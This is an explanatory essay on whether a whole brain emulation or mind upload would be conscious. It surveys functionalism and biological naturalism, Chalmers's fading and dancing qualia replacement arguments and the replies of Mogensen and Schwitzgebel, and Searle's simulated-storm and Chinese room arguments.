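# Would an Emulated Brain Be Conscious?

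## What is a brain emulation, and what is being asked about it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as a computer program. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the version that most later work follows, which is to scan one brain in fine detail and use the scan to build software that does essentially what that brain would have done. In popular writing the procedure is called mind uploading, and an upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or that of any other mammal. Neuroscientists would like to, because they could run experiments on an emulation that they cannot run on a living brain, and clinicians could test treatments on it. Some people also hope to go on living as uploads after their bodies have died.

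That hope makes sense only if an upload would have experiences, a question that people who work on the engineering have mostly left alone. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 Oxford workshop whose participants set aside theory of mind, identity and ethics. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveyed the field again seventeen years after the roadmap and also left out consciousness. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind as much as to neuroscience, and discussing it requires some vocabulary from both.

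### What "conscious" means

A creature is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has experiences, such as seeing red, tasting coffee or feeling a pain in the knee. Under the usual definition, from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), a creature is conscious if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". By this definition, a stone is presumably not conscious. Bats perceive by sonar, and no human can imagine what that is like, but Nagel assumed that it is like something for the bat.

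Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, because the word "consciousness" has other uses. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, distinguishes it from access consciousness. A state is access conscious when the system can use the information in it to reason, report and act. A good emulation of a person would have access consciousness almost by definition, since it would describe what was in front of its cameras and act accordingly. Nagel argued that one can grant all of this and still ask about experience, because a description of a system's functions might also be true of robots that behaved like people but felt nothing. He added that perhaps no such robots could exist, but that nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

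### Neurons, synapses and neuromodulators

A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the McGovern Institute's interviews with brain researchers at MIT. Each neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and an electrical pulse (a "spike") runs down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a typical synapse, the pulse makes the sending cell release neurotransmitter molecules into a narrow gap. These bind to receptors on the receiving cell and slightly raise or lower its voltage, making it more or less likely to fire. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, which is a large part of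 how brains learn. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, are signalling chemicals that spread further, act more slowly, and change how large numbers of neurons respond to their other inputs. Animal brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers build connectomes mainly from electron microscope images, which show where the cells touch but little about which transmitters, receptors and channels are present. Without that information, researchers have not managed to emulate the brain activity of the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though they have had its wiring diagram for decades.

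### Emulation and behavioural imitation

A program can resemble a person without resembling the person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on an individual's diary. The model learns statistical patterns in the text and may convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary model cannot do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

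The diary model is a behavioural imitation, meaning that it matches a system's outputs without reproducing the internal dynamics that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those dynamics at some chosen level of detail. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, treats much the same definition of emulation as standard. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a "simulation", but "behavioural imitation" is less confusing because "simulation" more commonly covers any computer model of a process, including weather forecasts and emulations.

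Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t. Its next state depends on its present state and its input I, and its output O depends on its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the system has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. It reproduces the system's behaviour if it starts in a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is also the same rule as f when the model's states are paired with the original's. Without this condition, a cleverly chosen G could produce the right outputs even if F were wrong.

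No model of a brain is likely to meet even the condition on outputs if that condition is applied strictly. A circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original can grow until the two behave differently. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than that noise. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original might well have done.

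Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with stored bits. It ignores the currents in the chips, because they don't affect the result as long as the bits are right. Nobody knows which properties of a brain an emulation must copy and which it can ignore. Philosophers call the fineness of a description its grain, which can range from brain regions through single neurons down to molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the biological detail of a model on seven scales, including the accuracy of its connections, the variety of its cell types and its treatment of neuromodulators. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. They add that a model can meet their minimum for an emulation and still be inaccurate.

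### Three kinds of copy

People who disagree about whether a copied brain would be conscious sometimes have different copies in mind.

A physical duplicate has the same kinds of molecule as the original, in the same arrangement. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a teletransporter that builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person out of new matter. He assumes that the duplicate would have the same conscious states as the original. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can agree, because the duplicate has a living brain with real serotonin in it.

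A computer model of the brain's physics tracks particles or molecules and calculates from physical laws what each will do next. The computer contains numbers that represent serotonin, but no actual serotonin. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough for a mind, even if consciousness involves quantum effects, provided that mental facts depend on physical ones. Anyone who thinks that the chemicals themselves are needed will reject this. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered such a simulation far more detailed than necessary, and perhaps impossible to run.

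Most proposals for emulation aim at a computer model of the brain's functional organization, meaning the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. In the perfect case Chalmers describes, every neuron in the original has a computational counterpart with exactly the same input-output behaviour, and so does any other component that turns out to matter, inside neurons or outside them. Artificial or virtual eyes and limbs connect the model to an environment. When light reaches the artificial eyes, activity passes through counterparts of the optic nerve and visual cortex and ends in the action the original brain would have produced. Chalmers calls such a model a functional isomorph of the brain. As he says, this assumes that functional isomorphs are possible. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, no program will match them.

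The two computer models differ only in their level of detail, since a functional description whose parts are molecules is already close to a model of the physics. Both are made of different material from the physical duplicate, and the dispute over emulated consciousness is largely about whether this difference matters.

A model must also run. A scan of a brain on a disk does nothing, and few people would expect it to feel anything. Philosophers say that a physical system "implements" a computation when it really carries that computation out. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) adopts a definition that requires the system's physical states to correspond to the states of the computation and to follow one another in the corresponding order. This must hold for every input over which the computation is defined. A recording of one past run therefore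 does not implement the computation, because it would play out the same way whatever the input.

### Ways of uploading a person

In destructive uploading, one of three procedures Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer to record the neurons, other relevant components and their connections, and then load the results into a computer model. Current methods of mapping synapses are destructive in the same way. Researchers fix the tissue chemically after death and image it in slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick.

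Gradual uploading would take place in a living person. In the version that philosophers discuss most, a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, and takes its place. A computer outside the head might do the processing and communicate with the device by radio. The procedure continues neuron by neuron until none of the originals is left.

Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact, so afterwards there are two candidates for being the person. The same devices might work if they copied the neurons without replacing them. A brain scanner would be simpler, but it would have to record the activity of single neurons and synapses from outside the skull, which existing non-invasive scanners are far from able to do.

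Anyone considering one of these procedures will want to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers divides this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. An upload might be conscious and still be a different person. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise list "mind emulation" and "personal identity emulation" as separate criteria of success, but examine neither. For practical purposes, the question about consciousness comes first, because if the upload is not conscious, then on Chalmers's view the person has arguably ceased to exist, or has at best a "zombified" existence.

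### Three positions

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Chandaria and colleagues compare this to defining a heart as something that pumps blood, a definition that a titanium device can meet as well as a muscle can. On this view, functional organization matters for consciousness, and material matters only as a means of providing that organization.

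Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant roles are computational, so carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness on any hardware. A functionalist can reject this, for example by holding that the role of pain includes real effects on hormones and the regulation of a body.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things that ordinary computers lack. Its defenders include the philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. They point to properties such as brain chemistry and how organisms keep themselves alive. Some versions allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the same causal powers.

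Chalmers argues that uploads cannot be conscious if consciousness is essentially biological, but almost certainly can be if functionalism is right. He holds a strong form of functionalism about which systems are conscious. Under his principle of organizational invariance, systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences, whether they are made of neurons or silicon.

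### Correlates and mechanisms

Neuroscience has so far found correlates of consciousness, which do not settle which of these positions is right. A neural correlate of consciousness is classically defined as the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious experience (*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*).

Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, illustrates the search for such correlates with experiments on monkeys by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues. The experimenters trained monkeys to press different bars for different images, such as horizontal and vertical gratings, and then showed a different image to each eye. In humans this usually causes binocular rivalry, in which the person sees one image for a while and then the other, although the light reaching the eyes stays the same. The monkeys'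 responses also switched back and forth. In the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, many cells tuned to each grating kept firing whichever grating the monkey indicated. In the inferior temporal cortex, a much later stage, almost all the cells for the indicated grating fired and almost none of the cells for the other did, and this pattern changed when the monkey's response changed. The later area is therefore a better candidate for a correlate of what the monkey sees. Chalmers (1998) points out in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that nobody has a "consciousness meter", so the inference relies on treating a bar press as a sign of experience.

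A mechanism that explained consciousness would show why certain brain activity comes with experience, and which features of that activity are responsible, not just that the two occur together. Someone who knows that willow bark eases pain can't tell whether a pill without bark would work unless they also know which molecule in the bark acts on the body, and how. Neuroscientists studying consciousness are like someone who knows only that the bark works. Chalmers argues that they may one day explain completely how the brain makes information available for speech and action, but that this would leave open why experience goes along with it.

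Some researchers set a higher standard for correlates of consciousness. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* stresses that almost any two variables correlate to some degree, and that a useful correlate should help to explain features of the experience. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* recommends looking for variables in the brain that systematically change consciousness when they are altered. This would be better evidence than correlation because it helps to separate causes from things that merely accompany consciousness. But it would be evidence only about what affects consciousness in living brains, and a "mechanism" in this sense would still not explain why there is any experience at all. Researchers also disagree about what the correlates are. Chalmers's 1998 paper already listed twenty proposals, from rhythmic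 firing in the cortex to quantum effects inside cells.

A brain's functional organization and its chemistry always occur together, which is a problem for emulation. When the cells in the monkeys' temporal cortex fired, they also released transmitters, moved ions across membranes and burned sugar, and the recordings do not show which of these the experience depended on. An emulation would reproduce the pattern of activity without the substances. Its builders would not have to know beforehand which of the two consciousness depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that emulating a brain requires knowing its components and how they interact, and that researchers could learn all this without learning how the components produce consciousness.

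## Would a person stay conscious if neurons were replaced one at a time?

If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, as in gradual uploading, what would happen to the person's experience? The brain's chemistry would gradually disappear while its functional organization stayed the same. Nobody can do this to a living brain, but several philosophers discussed imaginary cases like it in the 1980s. Chalmers (1995) used them in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend organizational invariance, his principle that the same organization brings the same experiences. He developed the argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and applied it to uploading in 2010.

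### The fading qualia argument

"Qualia" are the qualities of experiences, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. Philosophers who doubt that organization is enough for consciousness often describe a system that has the organization but seems unlikely to have any qualia. Ned Block imagined the people of China interacting in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain. It seems bizarre that China would then have a headache. Chalmers replied that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion cells could have one, and yet they do. Experiments are unlikely to settle which intuition is right, so in his argument Chalmers tries to work out what else a doubter would have to believe.

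It runs as follows:

1. Assume that a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person has no experiences. Call it Robot.
2. A series of intermediate systems connects the person to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them have the same functional organization.
3. The person is conscious and Robot is not, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes in a single step or fades over many.
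4. It is very implausible that experience vanishes in a single step.
5. It is very implausible that experience fades while the organization stays the same.
6. The assumption about Robot is therefore very implausible, and Robot is probably conscious.

The first chip has sensors that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones. It computes what the neuron would have done and releases the appropriate signals to the neighbouring cells. When surgeons replace one of those neighbours, the two chips can communicate digitally and no longer need sensors between them. As the silicon region grows, chemical signalling remains only around its edge. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, surgeons replace them too. The description of the brain's organization has to be detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks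 a description at the level of neurons is probably enough. Every system in the series therefore talks and behaves the same way.

If experience vanished in a single step, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would turn a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers argues that nothing else in nature works like this. In every known fundamental law, one quantity depends continuously on another, and even in chaotic systems, where small causes have large effects, intermediate causes have intermediate effects. In the 2010 version, he adds that surgeons could divide the crucial component into ten parts and replace them one at a time. Experience would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish when a single part was replaced. If it vanished, that part could be divided in the same way, until either experience faded or replacing a minute piece of a neuron took a person from a rich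 mental life to none.

The argument against fading uses a character called Joe, who has had about half of his brain replaced. The person at the start of the series is at a basketball game with shouting fans, players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and a throbbing headache. Joe is in the same situation. If experience fades, he sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, and shades that used to look different now look the same. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as only a twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms, tells the shades apart and complains about the noise. If judging is a matter of how a brain processes information, he also judges that all these experiences are vivid.

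Joe is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he could not correct the mistake by reflecting. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, and such people can generally judge their own experiences accurately. Robot's mistake would be less puzzling, since if Robot has no experiences, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. Experience does fade in everyday life, for example when someone is falling asleep, but the person's functioning changes too, and drowsy people do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences.

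The nearest real cases are patients who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their belief-forming processes are damaged and they confabulate, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. In 2010 Chalmers also predicted that people would not seriously doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives who had been partly uploaded and were behaving normally. He is probably right, but people's belief would be weak evidence of consciousness, because the friends and relatives would behave the same way if their experiences were fading.

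### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open what Robot's experiences are like. Robot might see blue where the original person sees red, and the systems in between might see various purples. None of them would be badly mistaken, because every distinction they claimed to see would be in their experience. Chalmers needs another argument to rule out this possibility, which philosophers call inverted qualia.

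Suppose that a person sees red when looking at an apple, and that the silicon isomorph sees blue. Between them is a series of systems with 10 percent of the brain replaced, 20 percent, and so on. Ten steps that were each too small to notice could not lead from red to blue, so some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, although only a tenth of their parts differ. For simplicity, suppose that one of the pair is an ordinary person who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue and has a silicon circuit in one small region of his brain.

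Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the ordinary person's head as a backup. A switch connects either the neural circuit or the silicon one to the rest of the brain. The person sees a red apple when the neural circuit is connected and a blue one when the silicon circuit is connected, because they then have the same working parts as Bill. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple's colour "dance" between red and blue. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would notice nothing, even while attending closely to the colour.

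If this argument works, an isomorph has the same kind of experiences as the original, not merely some experiences. The person in it also makes a more striking mistake than Joe does, since they miss a sudden change from red to blue. Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change constantly while its functions stay the same, so if experience depended on such details, everyone's qualia might be dancing all the time. A biological naturalist can answer that the important difference is between living cells and chips, and ordinary molecular turnover never replaces cells with chips.

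In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia much harder to accept than fading qualia. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, says Chalmers has since changed his mind and regards the fading argument as stronger. Mogensen does not give Chalmers's reasons, but switching between a neural and a silicon cortex does raise a difficulty that Joe's case avoids. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. They call the person "CarboBob" when the neural cortex is connected and "SiliBob" when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, but it does not follow that either of them experiences a shift between the colours, which would require remembering the earlier colour. If SiliBob uses the silicon cortex to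 remember it, he may remember the apple as blue, and his memory will match what he sees.

Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. He keeps the replaced portion small because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Van Heuveln and colleagues answer that there is no neutral way to count the people involved, because one can reasonably define an individual by either physical parts or functional organization. A functionalist can point out that people do not normally become someone else when a tenth of their brain changes, for instance after an injury. Still, the dancing argument has to assume that the same person lasts through the switch, while the fading argument does not, because it concerns what Joe believes about his experience at a single moment.

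### How much the arguments would establish

Chalmers says that both arguments make organizational invariance plausible but do not prove it. Nobody can strictly disprove even the hypothesis that only one being is conscious. An opponent can accept without contradiction that Joe is possible, but the argument is meant to show how much else they would have to accept.

The conclusion is also only about what the laws of nature allow. A universe in which silicon isomorphs felt nothing might be conceivable, but that would not show that ours is like that. Chalmers calls his conclusion "nonreductive functionalism", meaning that in the actual world the right organization is always enough for experience, whether or not experience is something more than that organization. People who believe that experience is not physical can accept this, as can many who believe that it is.

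Both arguments assume that silicon isomorphs are possible. If they are not, organizational invariance might still be true, but it would not apply to any silicon system. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, reports that several philosophers doubt a chip could do a neuron's job, because neurons rely on processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide that probably cannot be copied without the chemistry itself.

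If isomorphs are possible, the conclusion also applies to systems very unlike a brain. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who each do one neuron's work. They then take over one another's jobs until only one is left, who keeps written records of every neuron's state. He accepts that this system would have experiences if the marks on paper preserved the original causal organization, although the person updating them would not share those experiences. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to look for a faulty step in the argument. Supporters of emulation need something like Chalmers's conclusion to be true, because a computer running an emulation would also have far fewer processors than the brain has neurons, so each processor would have to handle many neurons in turn. The argument does not support consciousness in a system that only imitates the brain's behaviour,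 because that system lacks the original's organization.

### Between fading and vanishing

The series of replacements resembles an old puzzle about heaps. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then even a single grain seems to be a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument in the same way, saying that replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing all of them makes none either. This version is no better than the argument about sand, but Chalmers does not rely on it. He allows that consciousness might fade gradually, and objects only to what the halfway cases would have to be like.

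Mogensen argues that vagueness undermines Chalmers's version too. Suppose that consciousness is essentially a kind of activity in neural tissue, much as water is essentially H₂O. How much of the active matter has to be neural for the whole to count as a brain? A brain with one chip in it surely counts and an assembly with one neuron left surely does not, but for many of the assemblies in between, there may be no fact of the matter. Mogensen compares them to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze of anyone else.

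Mogensen labels the systems in the series X₁ to Xₙ, where X₁ is the original person and Xₙ is Robot, and calls the vivid experience of the basketball game E. X₁ definitely has E and Xₙ definitely lacks it. The overall pattern of activity is the same in every system, so no system has an experience other than E, such as a dim and muffled version of the game. It is indeterminate whether the systems in the middle have E, and therefore whether they have any experience at all.

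This lets Mogensen avoid both options in Chalmers's argument. On many theories of vagueness, borderline statements are neither true nor false. If so, there is no i for which "Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ does not" is true, so it is not true of any particular step that experience vanishes there. Experience does not fade in Chalmers's sense either. On theories that allow degrees of truth, the statement that the system has E gradually becomes less true. Joe claims to be having a vivid experience, and he is never both definitely conscious and wrong about it.

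Other philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the marks no longer form a sentence. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might degrade while its content stays vivid until the experience ends.

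Mogensen is less impressed by a mathematical defence of sudden loss that Sebastián and Martínez proposed in 2024. They imagined that the vividness H of an experience obeys the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. As L falls, H can remain steady at a positive value until L passes a critical point, after which H falls to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. H would also pass through all the intermediate values on its way down, so experience would still fade, if only briefly.

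Mogensen's reply faces a problem if surgeons replace the neurons in a different order. Suppose they replace all the neurons that encode visual information and then stop. If vision and hearing each depend only on their own neurons, Joe now definitely hears the crowd and definitely sees nothing, yet he insists that he can see the uniforms. This would be as bad a mistake as the one Chalmers described. To avoid it, Mogensen assumes that activity in the auditory areas produces experience only as part of an integrated pattern across the brain, a view he calls neural holism. Joe then can't definitely lose his sight while definitely keeping his hearing. In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) called needing this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

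The assumption fits theories on which consciousness involves sharing information across the brain, and Chalmers accepts a similar holism about experience, with caveats. One reason to reject it is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's view that local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. But if Lamme is right, healthy people may have experiences that they cannot introspect and report, which casts doubt on Chalmers's premise that rational people generally judge their experiences correctly. Mogensen concludes that the argument has problems whether or not holism is true, although he allows that there may be reasons to reject holism that don't support Lamme's view.

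A functionalist can reply that holism has an odd consequence: a perfect prosthesis can threaten consciousness more than the injury it repairs. When someone loses their sight through damage to the visual cortex, they can still hear, and Mogensen agrees that their hearing is conscious because the remaining brain-wide pattern is entirely biological. Suppose surgeons then replace the lost tissue with chips that do everything it did. If the chips make up enough of the system, holism implies that it is indeterminate whether the patient hears anything, or has any experience at all.

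Many philosophers, including Chalmers, also have the intuition that a system either has experiences or doesn't, with nothing in between. Mogensen replies that humans evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe in, and that almost any physical theory describes the basis of consciousness in vague terms. His argument seems stronger than the intuition, so his case depends mainly on holism. If holism is true, someone can identify experience with brain activity without having to believe in a person like Joe. That makes the biological view easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that the view is correct.

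### Would Joe's mistake be so strange?

In a 1992 book that Chalmers quotes, Searle described a replacement in which the patient knows that something is wrong. The patient's conscious experience shrinks as the chips go in. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind," but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that there is a red object in front of them. Unlike Joe, who is massively wrong about his fading experience, this patient has true beliefs about it, and only the spoken reports are false.

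Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could constitute these new beliefs. The surviving neurons are doing exactly what they did when they helped to support the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and Searle would hardly attribute the patient's alarm to the chips. The alarm would have to be independent of everything happening in the brain, which few people on either side of the dispute believe is possible. Searle also suggested that the chips might leave the patient paralysed. In that case they would not be doing the neurons' job, so the patient would not be a functional isomorph, and Chalmers's principle would not apply.

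Block accepts that Joe could be mistaken and denies that this is absurd. Chalmers says that Joe has no functional pathology. As Mogensen reports, Block answers that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which is naturally described as a pathology. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organization is normal assumes that only organization matters, which is the point in dispute.

Defenders of Chalmers can say that pathologies normally affect how a person thinks. Patients who deny their blindness, for example, confabulate when questioned. But however long a doctor examined Joe, they would find that he reasoned sensibly from the information he had and that all his circuits sent the right signals. A disease whose only symptom was missing experience would be very unusual. This reply has some force, but nobody has examined a person whose brain is half silicon, and known diseases may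 be a poor guide to what could go wrong in such a brain.

One could also object that the argument is circular. Chalmers relies on the premise that conscious, rational people can judge their experiences correctly. Someone who thinks experience depends on organization will expect this to hold for Joe, whose organization is normal, but someone who thinks it depends on chemistry will expect it to hold only for people whose chemistry is intact. So it might seem that only those who already accept the conclusion can rely on the premise.

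Chalmers bases the premise on observations of people, not on functionalism, so his argument is not circular. Scientists routinely extend a regularity to new cases until they find a reason to stop. But all the observations come from people with living brains, so they support the narrower claim that judgment matches experience in living brains just as well as the broader claim that Chalmers needs. His argument therefore extrapolates well beyond the evidence.

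The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch are already committed to the possibility of someone like Joe. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that the view they defend, integrated information theory, implies gradual fading. The paper describes a hypothetical advocate of the theory who undergoes the procedure and keeps insisting that he is conscious, although his own theory implies that he will eventually be wrong.

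### Why would a doubter trust Joe?

Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's argument should not persuade its intended audience, people who suspect that a silicon isomorph might have no experiences. Robot, the isomorph at the end of the replacement series, says that it is having vivid experiences. These people don't believe it, or they would not need an argument. But the system just before Robot says the same thing and differs from it by a single neuron, so it would be odd to trust that system's report and not Robot's.

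The same goes for the system before that, and so on back towards Joe, who is somewhere in the middle of the series. At the other end is an ordinary person, whose reports the doubter trusts. The doubter could extend that trust forwards to Joe, or their distrust of Robot backwards to him, and Chalmers has not given them a reason to prefer one to the other. Saying that genuine introspection is never wrong does not help, because the doubter will then wonder whether Joe is really introspecting or only producing the words.

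Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. In his simplified picture of introspection, one part of the brain sends queries to the others, such as whether an experience of red is going on in the visual areas. If surgeons replace the visual areas with chips that respond exactly as the neurons would have, the introspecting part receives the usual answer and draws the usual conclusion, even if the chips produce no experience. He compares this to a person with excellent eyesight calling a red tree green because they are looking through a device that turns its red light green. He raises the same objection to dancing qualia, where the backup circuit sends the introspecting part the same signals as the circuit it replaces.

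One reply is that Chalmers doesn't ask anyone to trust Joe, only to consider how strange it would be for a conscious and rational person to be so wrong. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be simpler if everyone in the series were conscious and reported their experiences accurately. But the doubter suspects that nature may not be so simple here. The explanation of Joe's error also makes the error look much less strange than Chalmers suggests.

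Functionalists can give a better reply by applying Schwitzgebel's explanation to ordinary people. If the introspecting part of a brain would get the same signals with or without the experience, then those signals are not good evidence of experience in anyone. A commenter on Mogensen's paper makes this point in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How to resist the fading qualia argument*. The commenter argues that introspection is sensitive only to causal and functional details that a brain shares with a simulation of it, so the brain has no more reason than the simulation to believe in its own consciousness. Doubters who trust their own introspection but distrust Joe's therefore need to explain why the two differ.

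Doubters might say that people are aware of their own experiences directly, rather than through signals that could be the same without those experiences. The commenter leans towards a more radical view, illusionism, which holds that phenomenal consciousness is a kind of illusion. Few doubters will want to accept this, since their original worry was that Robot lacked something real. The fading qualia argument is still weaker than it first appears, because someone who is undecided about Robot can reasonably stay undecided about Joe. But the exchange gives no positive reason to think that Joe's experience would fade.

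Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that neurons are probably not special, but for a different reason. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* describes an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober about a universe containing at least a thousand species that make long-term plans, talk and cooperate as people do, many of them built from very different materials. If humans alone were conscious, they would be suspiciously special, as if they lived at the exact centre of the universe. This argument doesn't require functional isomorphs or trust in Joe's introspection. But such aliens might well be living organisms with a different chemistry, and a biological naturalist could accept that they were conscious while denying that a computer program could be.

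## Does simulating a conscious process produce consciousness?

A well-known reason for doubting that a computer program could be conscious is that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Searle used this example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), along with a simulated fire that burns nothing down. However detailed a storm simulation is, the computer contains only numbers that stand for air and water. Searle thought that a simulated brain would likewise contain only numbers that stand for brain activity, and that it would be a mistake to expect it to have experiences.

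### Storms and calculators

Some simulations have the property they simulate. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Similarly, when someone types 7 × 8 into a simulated calculator on a phone, the phone really multiplies the numbers and gets 56.

A computer model of water isn't wet, because wetness depends on what a thing is made of. Things made of different materials can do the same calculation, because calculating depends only on how a thing's states follow from its inputs and earlier states. A good enough emulation of a brain will be conscious if consciousness is like calculating, but no emulation will be if it is like wetness.

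Neither Searle's storm nor the calculator shows whether experience comes from the brain's material, as rain comes from clouds, or from its organization. Each comparison is convincing to someone who already accepts the view it illustrates. Chalmers bases his view on the replacement arguments and uses the calculator only to explain why the storm is not a counterexample.

An organ can also have properties of both kinds. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, discusses mechanical hearts, which pump blood as natural hearts do. But a natural heart also releases hormones and helps regulate metabolism, and patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle health problems because the device does neither. Similarly, an emulated brain might keep a person's memory and ability to reason but lose their experiences.

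Another answer to Searle is that simulated rain does make simulated people wet. Kanai and Ma say that simulated water could make a virtual body float or dissolve virtual salt. This is true, but it offers little reassurance to someone considering uploading, because simulated rain is wet only in relation to other things in the simulation, and pain does not seem to be relative in this way. For an upload to be in pain, something must actually hurt, and it isn't enough that the upload is in pain according to the simulation.

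### The Chinese room and the water pipes

For his main argument in the 1980 paper, Searle imagined sitting in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same instructions would do nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He later applied the argument to consciousness.

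The instructions in the Chinese room might only imitate a Chinese speaker's behaviour, which would make the case irrelevant to emulation. Searle considered this objection, which he called the brain simulator reply. It supposes that the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a native speaker's brain. Searle responded by replacing the Chinese characters with a network of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the answer eventually comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

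A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man, who is only one component, does not, just as no single neuron understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the network and work through the valve settings in his imagination. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this shows only that the man does not understand. He might be carrying out a process that has experiences he does not share. Chalmers says the same of the person who updates the paper records in his example.

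The idea that one head could contain two minds in this way is odd, but the case is already very odd. A man who turned one valve every second would need more than three million years to update each of the 100 trillion connections once. People who imagine the room tend to picture some plumbing and a man with a wrench, and see nothing there that could be conscious. But as Chalmers said in reply to Block, brain cells seem no more likely to produce consciousness. Failing to see how the pipes could understand Chinese is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't.

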